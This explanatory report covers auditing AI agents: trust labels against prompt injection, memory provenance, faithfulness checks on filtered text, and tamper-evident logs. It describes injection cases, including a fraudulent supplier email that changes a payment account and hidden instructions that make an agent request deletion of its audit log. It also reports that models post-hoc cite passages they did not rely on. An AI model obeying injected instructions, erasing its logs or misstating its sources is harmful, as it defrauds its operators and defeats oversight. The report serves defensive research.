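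CaMeL's results are similar. According to figures that *LACUNA* (2026) reproduces, CaMeL with o4-mini completed between 62.5% and 81.4% of tasks in AgentDojo's four groups and let through one attack in 949. Its performance depends heavily on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed only 1.4% of the tasks in one group, and in a *CapLite* test with a very small model it made 30 model calls without running any tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to teams of agents, predicts that the penalty will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Costa and colleagues also found that FIDES did better with a stronger reasoning model.

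### Labels that disappear

Labelling untrusted text helps only if later steps keep the label. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies how this fails when an agent turns its history into long-term memories. In what the paper calls "authority collapse", the memory keeps a claim but loses the record of who made it, and the agent later gives the claim more authority than its source had.

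In the invoice example, a manager might tell the agent that a supplier's account ends in 4471, or a stranger might claim the same thing in an email. Either could become the memory "The supplier's account ends in 4471". Even if the claim is true, the agent can't tell whether anyone at the company authorised its use.

Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but it came from the user in one and from a source without the user's authority in the other. They tested seven ways of writing memories with seven models, and authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining combination avoided it only by leaving out every unauthorised claim.

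Agents then received a memory and a task that depended on it. An ideal agent would act on every authorised claim and on no others.

| What accompanied the claim in memory | Acted on unauthorised claims | Acted on authorised claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| A mention of the source in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The lowest trust level of any source in the history | 5.1% | 5.1% |
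| A mention of the source and a separate authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Naming the source in the text helped much less than a separate label did. During compaction, a careful summarizer may therefore write "according to an email" and still leave the agent likely to act on the claim.

In a test of the whole process, a model identified the message behind each memory and ordinary code turned that message's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, with almost no change in legitimate ones. But the memory writer had left out 94 of the 350 authorised claims, and the labels couldn't help with those.

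A label can also be missing from the beginning. Microsoft warned in a May announcement that its framework would treat the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted, but the documentation now lists "untrusted" as the default. An auditor investigating why a payment went through may need to know which version and settings the company was using. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works and found more attention to storing and retrieving what agents remember than to governing it, which makes gaps like these unsurprising.

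### Labels that spread too far

The third row of the table shows the opposite problem. Giving every memory the lowest trust level of any source in the history stopped most unauthorised actions, but it stopped legitimate ones just as often. The same problem occurs within a single run. Microsoft acknowledges that once the agent reads one untrusted item, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes that item. An agent that opened an advertisement in the morning might need approval for every payment for the rest of the day.

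Researchers call this "label creep". Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated it in teams of agents, without using a language model, in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, sending all messages through a central agent raised the share of calls with a sensitive label by about five percentage points over an ideal layout. Dividing the tools among more agents reduced the spread of labels, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Labels still spread in the ideal layout, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that operators also need controlled ways to relax them.

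Shah and Kathrotia suggest several ways to keep one untrusted item from causing a whole summary to be marked untrusted. A harness can summarize trusted and untrusted messages separately, record a source for each claim, use placeholders for old tool results, or keep untrusted text in variables. All of these also give an auditor a clearer record.

Another approach is to estimate which inputs affected an output and keep only their labels. In its main test, *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the label creep this way and let no attack through its integrity policy, but it missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. An auditor should therefore treat each label removal as an estimate, and the log should keep the earlier label too.

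A person can also vouch for a piece of text, which security researchers call endorsement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that agents sometimes have good reason to follow an outside document, and that endorsement lets them do so for a defined purpose. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless email that lists ten tasks. A person can endorse the email once instead of approving each task separately.

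### The invoice with labels

A company could combine these methods to handle the supplier's email as follows:

1. The user asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the harness marks this request as trusted.
2. The agent finds the supplier's message. The harness stores the text as an untrusted variable and gives the planning model only its name.
3. The planning model asks the quarantined model whether the message announces a change of bank account, and allows only "yes" or "no". The answer is "yes".
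4. Under a company rule, that answer puts the payment on hold. The harness shows an employee the whole message and where it came from.
5. The employee phones the supplier on a known number and reads out the new account. If the supplier confirms it, the employee updates the supplier register and the agent pays the new account. If not, the agent pays the old one, and the company gives the criminal's account number to the police.

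When the filter marks the sentence instead of deleting it, the employee has an account number to check, so the fraud and the genuine notice no longer lead to the same payment.

The labels alone would not have achieved this. A planning model could take the account number from the register without checking the email, satisfy every policy, and pay the old account, just as the agent with the filtered copy did. An investigator would still find the complete email afterwards, but the supplier would be no better off. The company also needs the question in step 3 and the rule in step 4.

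Step 3 is also less well tested than the rest, because Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo trials. A hostile email might influence the answer, but the attacker would gain little, because a "yes" leads to a phone call and a "no" leaves the payment going to the old account. The more likely harm is a wrong "no" about a genuine notice.

Endorsing the email would be a mistake. If an employee vouched for it because it looked familiar, the criminal's account number would become trusted data and the policy would allow the theft. Updating the register after the phone call is safer, because the employee vouches only for the number the supplier confirmed, not everything in the email.

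### When deletion is still needed

The law bars some data from reaching the model or the outside company that runs it. If the agent only has to pass a password or an account number from one tool to another, the harness can hold it in a variable and pass it along without showing it to any model. But if the agent needs to know what a document contains, the quarantined model has to read it, and that model often runs on another company's servers. The harness must then remove the forbidden data before the call, preferably leaving numbered labels in its place.

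Deletion also makes sense when the agent's main output is text for people to read. A policy on tool calls won't keep a planted sentence out of a briefing or a reply to a customer, but a sanitizer might. Deletion makes sense too for agents whose models are too weak to plan with variables, and for older tools with no policies attached. In these cases the harness can delete the text from the model's input and keep the original, with its label, in a separate store.

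If the company isn't allowed to keep the data either, it must delete the original. Marking can't avoid this because it requires someone to keep the full text. The harness can still leave a visible marker where the data was and record its source, its type and the rule that required its removal.

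## Which version of the text a faithfulness check should use

Checking the agent's report on the invoice means comparing it with a version of the email, and the three approaches preserve different versions. An operator who stores everything has the original email and the filtered copy. One who stores only hashes has neither, unless the email is still in the mailbox. One who marks text has the original, but the planning model may have received only a variable name. The choice of version matters because a sentence can pass when checked against one and fail against another, as "The supplier's email gave no other account" did.

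### Support and influence

A faithfulness check can address three separate questions. A manager who wants to know whether the agent behaved sensibly should ask whether the text in the model input supported the claim. Someone about to act on the agent's report needs to know whether the original source supports the claim. An investigator deciding what to repair usually also needs to know whether the input text led the model to make the claim.

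Wang and colleagues distinguish support from influence in their survey and give a test for each. To test support, a person takes the evidence as given and judges whether it justifies the claim, using a standard set in advance. The agent need not have read the evidence. To test influence, the person removes or changes the text, whether or not it was true, then runs the step again and sees whether the agent behaves differently.

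The survey also defines a weaker relation, "use", which means only that the harness supplied a text to a step. A passage that a filter removed before the step doesn't count as used, although it may still support the agent's claim. The harness can log use directly, but even the most detailed log can't show whether a text supports a claim or how it shaped a decision. Support has to be judged, and tracing a text's influence usually takes another run. Wang and colleagues therefore advise operators who want auditable agents to fund replay and a clear judging procedure before more detailed logging.

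### Four possible results

Checking a claim against both versions gives one of four results.

| Which version supports the claim | Likely explanations | What to examine next |
|---|---|---|
| Both | The model reported what it read, or already knew it | The cause, if it matters |
| Filtered copy only | The filter changed the meaning, or removed a condition or an exception | The filter |
| Original copy only | The model answered from memory, guessed, or found the fact elsewhere | Other inputs, and gaps in the log |
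| Neither | The model invented or misread something, or relied on a source outside the comparison | The model, the user's request and the agent's memory |

A filter that rewrites text can easily produce a claim that only the filtered copy supports. *When Less is More* (2026) gives examples of compressors that change a white strawberry to a red one, or a doctor calling a nurse to a nurse calling a doctor. A model that repeats the compressed text misstates the source even though it is faithful to its input.

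To see how this affects a score, suppose the supplier's email is longer than before and reads:

*Invoice 2207 for £4,800 is due on 30 June. We delivered 40 chairs on 3 May. Two were damaged, so we will credit £240. A 2% discount applies if you pay by 15 June. Our bank account has changed to 60418823. Please return the damaged chairs to our Leeds warehouse.*

A sanitizer replaces the sentence about the account with a placeholder, and a model then shortens the rest:

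*Invoice 2207, £4,800, due 30 June. 40 chairs delivered 3 May. Two damaged, £240 credit. 2% discount applies. [REMOVED] Supplier will collect damaged chairs.*

The agent's report makes ten claims.

| Claim in the report | Filtered copy supports it | Original copy supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice is for £4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| It is due on 30 June | Yes | Yes |
| The supplier delivered 40 chairs on 3 May | Yes | Yes |
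| Two chairs were damaged | Yes | Yes |
| The supplier will credit £240 | Yes | Yes |
| The company can deduct 2% when it pays | Yes | No, only until 15 June |
| The supplier will collect the damaged chairs | Yes | No |
| The email gives no new bank account | Yes, if the checker ignores the placeholder | No |
| The supplier has a warehouse in Leeds | No | Yes |
| The supplier received last month's payment | No | No |
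| **Score** | **8 out of 10** | **6 out of 10** |

The scores differ by two claims, although the verdicts differ on four. In general, if *b* claims have support only in the filtered copy, *c* only in the original, and *n* is the total number of claims, the scores differ by (*b* − *c*)/*n*. When *b* equals *c*, the scores are identical no matter how many verdicts differ. The operator therefore needs the verdict on each claim, not just the two scores.

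The three claims that only the filtered copy supports seem to result from the filtering, and retraining the agent wouldn't fix them. The claim about Leeds is true, but nothing in the filtered email supports it. The agent may have read the address in an earlier message.

Claims that something is absent need special care, because deleting text can make them look true. A checker that sees a placeholder should answer "can't tell" when asked whether the email gives a new account. If the filter left no marker, nothing in the text shows that anything was removed, so the checker may accept a false claim that the email gives no new account.

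### How automatic checks work

The usual method has three steps:

1. A model splits the answer into claims that can each be true or false.
2. A checker reads each claim with the reference text and decides whether the text entails it, meaning that someone who accepts the text should also accept the claim.
3. The program divides the number of supported claims by the total.

To check a citation, the program repeats the second step using only the cited passage. Wang and colleagues count it as a failure if a cited passage does not support the sentence, or if a passage that supports the sentence is not cited.

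These steps come from older research on fact-checking and summaries. FEVER (2018) supplied claims to check against Wikipedia, SummaC (2022) tested whether source text entailed its summary, FActScore (2023) split answers into small facts, and ALCE (2023) scored citations. RAGAS (2024) brought claim-level scoring to systems that answer from retrieved text. MiniCheck (2024) showed that a small model trained on synthetic examples could check claims as well as GPT-4.

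The standard test is LLM-AggreFact, which contains 29,320 claims labelled by people. It measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. The figures below come from *ThinknCheck* (2026), which describes a small checker that writes out its reasoning, and *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), which combines the answers of three models.

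| Checker | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4% |
| ThinknCheck-1B | 78.1% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | 79.5% |

Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore but have published its verdict on every claim so that others can recompute the score. On average, it accepts 81.9% of supported claims and rejects 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its three models, used alone, accepts 89.1% but rejects only 66.6%. Splitting up the text helps with long summaries that contain one wrong detail. On a set of news summaries, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while that model alone caught 21.

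These error rates shrink the difference between two versions of a text. If *p* is the true share of supported claims, *s* the share of supported claims that the checker accepts, and *u* the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, then

measured score = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *u*)

With GauntletScore's average rates, true scores of 80% and 60% would be measured as about 70% and 58%, so a real gap of 20 points would shrink to about 12 even if the checker did equally well on both texts.

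A faithfulness checker may well do worse on compressed text. ThinknCheck reports that a version of its checker trained with rewards drifted towards accepting any claim that reused the document's wording. A compressor that keeps most of the words but drops "not" would mislead such a checker.

Unsupported claims are still common enough to be worth checking for. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard that tests how well models summarize a supplied document. The latest models from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, had hallucination rates from 6.5% to 19.2%.

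### Checks on text with missing evidence

Some tools count an answer as faithful if the source text doesn't contradict it. This gives misleadingly high scores when a filter has removed most of the text, because missing text can't contradict anything. A filter that deleted every email would therefore appear to improve faithfulness. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that one such tool gave answers a score of 0.978 when the model had received no documents, compared with about 0.90 when it had.

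An incomplete log causes the opposite error. *MuninAI* (2026) tested whether the harness in its system of research agents made answers more faithful, and found no effect on two models in three separate runs. But the log had left out passages that the agents retrieved at some stages, so the judge couldn't credit claims based on them. Every run had the same gap, so repeating the test didn't reveal the mistake. With the complete log, the harness cut the share of answers with no supported claims from 38% to 3% on one model and from 27% to 7% on the other.

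A low score may also be hard to interpret. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found average faithfulness of 0.702 with a word-level compressor and 0.775 without one, and attributes the drop to lost information. But if a check uses the compressed text, a drop like this could mean that the model guessed more often, or that it made the same claims and the compressed text no longer supported them. Checking the claims against the original text as well would help distinguish between these explanations.

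An operator can also check the filter directly by testing whether the original supports the claims in the filtered copy. In *EffComp* (2026), three commercial models ran this check on the output of several compressors. On average, they judged that the original did not fully support 53% of the texts from one rewriting compressor, 34% from another, and 25% from EffComp, which only selects existing text. The 25% may include mistakes by the judges, which were small models, but selecting text can also change its meaning, as the discount in the supplier's email shows.

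Comparing the agent's answers before and after filtering catches some losses of evidence. In a pilot for *KEEP-Bench* (2026), a model had to find two answers in a long text. It found both in 94% of cases when given the original, 96% when given compressed copies that kept the evidence, and 11.5% when given copies that had lost some of it.

But those questions were hard to answer without the text. When a model can guess or remember the answer, it may give the same reply even after the evidence is lost. Lei and Liu (2026) call this "silent evidence loss" in *SELD*. Suppose a compressor removes "Drive on the right" from an American travel guide. One model may still answer "the right" by default, so the check passes, while another model given the same copy answers "the left". On one set of questions, models repeated 18% to 22% of their correct answers when given a text that supposedly didn't contain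 the answer.

Lei and Liu detect these losses by looking at the answers a model didn't give. Before it writes the first token of an answer, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Their program takes the logarithms of these probabilities, once with the original text *O* and once with the compressed text *X*, and subtracts the average from each list. If *v*(*O*) and *v*(*X*) are the resulting lists, the score is

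SELD(*X*) = 1 − cos(*v*(*O*), *v*(*X*))

The score is zero when the two lists have the same pattern, even if the model is more confident with one text than the other. It rises when the model's preferences among the possible answers shift.

To test SELD, Lei and Liu deleted a supporting sentence from a text and, separately, an unrelated sentence of exactly the same length. A method passed if it gave a higher score to deleting the supporting sentence. When neither deletion changed the answer, SELD passed 82.7% of the time. A standard comparison of the two probability distributions passed 70.3% of the time, and a check of how likely the original answer remained passed 53.9%, close to chance.

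The method needs the original text and the full list of probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Lei and Liu tested it on English questions with open models of up to 14 billion parameters. It works better for comparing two edits of one document than for setting one alarm threshold for all documents.

### Whether the text led to the claim

*ProvenAI* (2026) tests whether each retrieved document influenced the answer by removing the documents one at a time. It reports this separately from whether the answer was correct and whether it cited the expected sources. The test can miss an influence when two sources contain the same fact, because removing either one does not change the answer.

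Changing a fact can be more informative than removing it. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built the 99,094 examples in *Faithfulness-QA* by replacing names in a text with others of the same type, so that the text conflicts with what a model may remember. A model that gives the new name is following the text. An investigator could do the same when replaying the invoice task, by putting an invented delivery date in the email and checking whether the agent reports it.

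How often a model falls back on memory depends a good deal on its instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the text it received and was then given true but irrelevant passages. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it could answer about 84% of the questions when given no text and a different instruction. If an agent like that gave an answer supported only by the original text, this would suggest a gap in the log more than use of the model's memory.

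Citations are weaker evidence of influence than they look, because a model can answer from memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this by copying four words from a model's answer to the end of a passage it hadn't cited, then asking the question again. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited that summary instead, though the article was still available.

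The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third set, and 2.9% on questions based on other web pages. Three versions of the model trained by reinforcement learning to search for answers did no better, probably because their training rewarded correct answers but not citations.

These figures come from a model with seven billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Either way, the citation shows where a reader can find the wording, but the model may have got it elsewhere. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't settle this, and instead alters parts of the model's internal computation to find which ones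 affect its citations. An auditor would need access to the model's weights to do that.

### Summaries that contain more than the history

Compaction makes the choice of text harder because the summary becomes the agent's main record of its earlier work. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 compaction prompts from agent programs and found requests for decisions or next steps in 21 of them. The model that writes the summary therefore adds its own plans, which the agent can't later distinguish from facts.

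Min and Chen ran the compressor from OpenClaw, a widely used agent program, on 90 tasks in simulated apps, three times each. The runs produced 667 summaries with 26,881 entries. A judge then checked whether each entry had a source in the apps' outputs or the previous summary.

| Section of the summary | Entries | No source found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
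| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-do items | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

Min and Chen call these shares upper bounds because the judge is strict. In a labelled sample of 300 decisions and to-do items, it accepted only 64.2% of the entries that had a source. The judge also doesn't count the user's task as a source, so a pending request that repeats the task can appear in the last column.

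The figures could also be too low because the previous summary counts as a source, so a plan invented in one summary can count as supported when the next one repeats it. This is partly why the share with no source fell from 29.2% at the first compaction to 12.6% at the third and later ones. An auditor who wants to know what the apps returned has to trace each entry back past the earlier summaries.

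Entries like these can lead an agent astray. After excluding nine failures caused by a faulty task, Min and Chen analysed 35 failed runs. In 29, the action that failed carried out a particular summary entry. The apps' earlier outputs supported four of these entries, contradicted three and contained nothing to support the other 22. Language models did the tracing, though two independent rounds agreed on whether each failing action carried out an entry. The failures came from only ten types of task, and nine of the 35 came from a single type.

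In a later test, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to leave meditation out, so in two of three runs the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to "no". The deletion would have passed a check against the summary. The third run succeeded with the same entry, so the entry made the error more likely but didn't guarantee it.

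Min and Chen's remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, works in three steps:

1. The usual compressor writes a summary.
2. A program splits it into entries, searches the apps' outputs for passages relevant to each, and sends everything to the judge in one request. The judge is Jev, the decision model in the accuracy table above, which returns a probability instead of text.
3. The program deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the rest exactly as written.

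The researchers tested this on two benchmarks with two agent models. The share of tasks that an agent completed in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. Average success rose by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three of the four settings and fell by 1.0 in the other. The judge cost less than $2 per thousand tasks. In three of the four settings, using the model that wrote the summary as the judge gave worse results than using no judge.

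An entry with a source can still be wrong. In the labelled sample, 92.2% of entries with a source were correct, compared with 90.6% of those without one. The method sometimes deletes useful notes, such as one that limited a text message to newly registered recipients. It is also another filter, so an operator who uses it should save the deleted entries and their scores.

The judge's timing is useful for audit, however. It works while the full history is still available, so it can compare a summary with its sources even if the operator later deletes them.

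### Tracing sentences back to their inputs

Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, describe a system from Lenovo that links each sentence an agent writes to the input it most resembles. It runs beside the agent and needs no access to the model's internals. For an output sentence *s*, it searches each input document for the stretch of text, or window, *w* with the highest score:

score(*w*) = average over words *t* in *s* of [highest similarity between *t* and any word in *w*] × √(length of *w*)

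The system then compares the meaning of the whole sentence with the best window from each document and picks the closest. If the similarity is 0.72, it assigns 72% of the sentence to that document and 28% to the model's own knowledge.

This method identified the right type of source (the user's request, a web page or the model itself) for 66% to 79% of sentences in answers from three models. Comparing each output sentence with every input sentence took about 17 times as long and was right only 41% to 57% of the time. A web page with thousands of sentences is likely to contain a close match by chance, so that approach attributed too many sentences to web pages.

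The evidence is still limited. The labelled test set has only 71 sentences, all in Chinese, and a language model helped to label them. When Hou and colleagues joined the test cases into longer sessions, accuracy fell to between 55% and 63%. The confidence scores did poorly at identifying which source was right, but better at separating inputs from the model's own knowledge.

More fundamentally, the system measures similarity, not influence. If the supplier register and a stranger's email give the same account number, it can't tell which one the agent relied on. It assigns the model whatever share is left after the similarity score, so a loose paraphrase of an email will look partly like the model's own knowledge. If the system searches the original email, it may also match a sentence that a filter removed before the model could read it. To trace influence, the operator has to give the system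 the text the model received.

### What a checker needs from the record

Each question needs a different comparison:

| Question | Comparison | What the operator has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent report what it read? | The claim with the model input | The complete input, including summaries, memories and placeholders |
| Can someone rely on the report? | The claim with the original copies | The originals, and when the agent retrieved them |
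| Did a filter change the meaning? | The filtered copy with the original | Both texts, and the rule or model that made the change |
| Did the text lead to the claim? | Runs with and without the text | Everything needed for replay, including the model version and settings |

The checker also has to identify which call produced a claim. An agent may read the supplier's email at step 4 and write its report at step 60, when the email is no longer in its context. If the checker compares the report only with the input at step 60, a correct claim may appear to have no support. The record should therefore link the report to the earlier steps and summaries that carried the fact forward.

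The record of the check should include the checker's version, its instructions and the standard it applied, since two judges with different standards will disagree about the same claim. GauntletScore keeps every model's answer on each part of a claim, so a reviewer can see why it reached its verdict.

An operator who wants to store as little as possible can run the checks during the task, while both versions are available, then keep only the verdicts and hashes of the texts. But even GauntletScore misses more than a fifth of unsupported claims on average, and nobody can repeat the check with a better tool once the texts are deleted.

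If the harness marks text instead of deleting it, the checker has to treat the two models separately. In the invoice example, the quarantined model read the whole email, so the checker should check its "yes" about a change of account against the original text. The planning model received only that "yes", so if its report gives the new account number, the number must have come from somewhere else, even if it matches the email exactly.

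## What makes a stored record trustworthy as evidence

A faithfulness check doesn't test whether the stored texts are genuine. In a dispute over the supplier's invoice, somebody will question whether they are, because the company that keeps the record may have to pay the bill a second time if the record doesn't support its case. An intruder or the agent itself may also have had a reason to change the record.

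People who want both versions stored rely on the archive to settle disputes. People who would store as little as possible can reply that an archive cannot settle a dispute if its owner can edit it, and that a 32-byte hash held by someone other than the operator may be better evidence than a terabyte held by the operator. People who favour marking depend on the record twice, because the harness uses the labels to decide what the agent may do and an auditor relies on them afterwards.

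### Chain of custody

A dozen people may handle a suspect's laptop before a trial, and the defence can suggest that any of them altered it. Forensic investigators therefore keep a chain of custody, a record of who held each piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it.

The international standard ISO/IEC 27037 (2012), *Guidelines for Identification, Collection, Acquisition and Preservation of Digital Evidence*, sets out the usual practice. Investigators identify where evidence may be, collect the device or acquire a copy of its data, and preserve both from change. The custody record should contain at least:

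- a unique identifier for the evidence
- who had access to it, when and where
- who took it out of storage and returned it, and when
- why they took it out, and on whose authority
- any unavoidable change to it, with the name of the person responsible and the reason

The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (2006), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises companies to have analysts work on a copy and compare its hash with the original's.

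Both documents are written for a trained person who arrives after the event. With an agent, the harness has to take the first steps, before live content can change. The entry for unavoidable changes also matters more, because a filter routinely alters the evidence, which a forensic technician tries never to do. Each time, the harness has to log the filter's version, the rule it applied and the text it removed.

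### What a United States court accepts

In a US federal court, a party that offers a document must first show that it is what the party claims it is. A witness used to do this in person. Two additions to the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since December 2017, let a qualified person do so in a written certificate. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

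Rule 902(13) covers records from an electronic process or system that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file if a process of digital identification, usually a hash comparison, authenticates the copy. An engineer at the company could certify the harness's payment record under the first rule and a copy of the supplier's email under the second.

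The filtered copy is harder to certify. An engineer could fairly easily certify the output of a fixed rule that replaces one sentence as an "accurate result", but might hesitate to say the same of a summary written by a language model. It would be safer to certify only that the filter produced the text, and to offer the original so that the court can judge the filtered copy's accuracy.

Either certificate establishes only that a record is authentic. In the spreadsheet example from the advisory committee's note on Rule 902(13), the certificate establishes that the spreadsheet came from the computer, but the other side can still argue that its figures are unreliable.

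### A hash chain of three records

In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it, so anyone who changes one record must also change every later one to keep the chain consistent. Haber and Stornetta (1991) described such a chain in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*.

A toy hash makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose each record is a single number, and

hash = remainder of (31 × previous hash + record) ÷ 997

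The first record has no predecessor, so its previous hash is zero.

| Record | Value | Hash as first written | Hash after someone changes record 2 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Last four digits of the account in the email | 8823 | 847 | 847 |
| 2. Sentences the filter removed | 1 | 336 | 335 |
| 3. Pounds the agent paid | 4800 | 261 | 230 |

Somebody who wants to hide the deletion changes record 2 from 1 to 0. Record 2 now hashes to 335, but record 3 still contains the old hash, 336, and the mismatch reveals the change. If the forger also replaces 336 with 335 in record 3, that record's own hash changes from 261 to 230. The three records now agree with one another, and only someone who noted down 261 beforehand can detect the forgery.

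The forger could restore this toy hash to 261 by changing the payment to £4,831. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find a change that restores the original hash.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, dealt with a machine that an attacker may later take over. Each record carries a keyed hash. After writing it, the machine replaces the key with a hash of the key and erases the old one:

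*K*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*K*ᵢ)

An attacker who breaks in at record 500 finds the key for that record but can't use it to recover the key for record 499. An auditor who holds the first key can derive the later keys and check every record. The attacker can still forge anything from record 500 onwards. Someone other than the operator has to hold the first key, because an operator who kept it could forge the whole log.

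### One record among a million

Checking a hash chain means going through all of it, which is awkward when an auditor needs one record out of a million and the others concern other people's emails. *A Digital Signature Based on a Conventional Encryption Function* (Merkle, 1987) describes a tree of hashes that avoids this. A program hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash, the root, is left.

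Suppose there are eight records and the auditor has record 3 and a trusted copy of the root. The operator supplies three more hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The auditor then computes

*h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄)

*h*₁₂₃₄ = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄)

root = *H*(*h*₁₂₃₄, *h*₅₆₇₈)

If the result matches the trusted root, record 3 was in the log when the operator computed that root.

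Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records has 20 levels above the records' own hashes. The proof therefore needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A list of every record's hash would take up about 34 megabytes.

The auditor learns almost nothing about the other records. Only one of the 20 hashes belongs to a single record, and the auditor can work out that record's content only if it is short enough to guess.

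This kind of proof can't show that something is absent from the log. If the company says nobody phoned the supplier, the auditor has to check every record that might mention a call.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a hash tree that provides short proofs that a growing log still contains its earlier entries unchanged. An auditor who keeps the tree's root hash from each day can therefore detect changes to earlier entries without storing the log.

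### Signatures, timestamps and copies held elsewhere

A digital signature identifies who wrote a record, which a hash does not. Diffie and Hellman proposed digital signatures in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976). The signer keeps a private key secret, and anyone with the related public key can check the signature. This suits a dispute between companies better than a keyed hash, which only a holder of the secret key can check. If the agent can read the private key, it can sign anything, so the harness or a separate hardware device should hold the key.

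A trusted timestamp shows that a text existed by a certain time. The operator sends only the text's hash to an outside authority, which adds the time, signs both and returns the result. A late timestamp is much weaker evidence than a prompt one, because a company that timestamps its log at the end of each month has up to a month to rewrite it.

Write-once storage prevents files from being overwritten or deleted until a set date. This protects against the loss of records, which a hash can detect but not reverse. An auditor should check whether an administrator can switch the protection off.

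The remaining safeguard is to keep a copy of the latest hash outside the operator's control, which is how the careful forger was caught. Surety, which sold timestamps based on Haber and Stornetta's work, began printing a weekly hash in the *New York Times* in 1995. Nobody could later replace every copy of the newspaper. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares modern ways of doing the same thing.

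| Where the latest hash goes | Whom the checker has to trust | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere outside the operator | The operator | Internal audits, with write-once storage |
| A timestamp authority | The authority | Companies that have agreed on one |
| A transparency log, which publishes hashes in a tree that others can check | The log's operator | Companies that already use the same log |
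| A public blockchain | The continued working of the blockchain | Parties that never agreed on an intermediary |

A company and its regular supplier could name an authority in their contract, so they would rarely need a blockchain.

### Recorders built for agents

Most agent logs have few of these protections. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents write to a simple file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. Wang and colleagues list the lack of tamper-evident traces as one of the main gaps in the 71 works they reviewed.

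*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize customer feedback. Hidden instructions in the feedback cause the model to request a database command that deletes the audit log.

The Agent Flight Recorder is the better tested of two recent systems that address this. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which policies applied, who approved it, what ran and what changed. It also records hashes of the sources the agent used, the code versions, and which agent delegated the task, but not the model's reasoning. It chains the records, groups them into trees of 100, and periodically puts a hash on a public blockchain. That hash covers the new tree's root and the previous hash, so a missing group leaves a visible gap.

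Bindschaedler and colleagues added these protections one at a time and tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions. In this table, a fork is a second complete history that differs from the first.

| Type of log | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
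| Structured records | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With trees as well | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With outside hashes as well | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain alone missed changes at one position in ten because no record follows the final one to expose a change. The last column matters most for the invoice dispute, because a company that rewrites its log and recalculates every hash creates a fork. Chaining inside the company did not detect these forks.

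The headline delay of 48 microseconds is the total time to record an event, about 27 microseconds more than a plain log takes. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more because the recorder builds a tree and signs a transaction after every hundredth event. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that storing hashes for 100,000 events externally on a low-cost blockchain network would cost $2.30. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of recent history unprotected. Cutting that gap to ten seconds would raise the cost to about $23.

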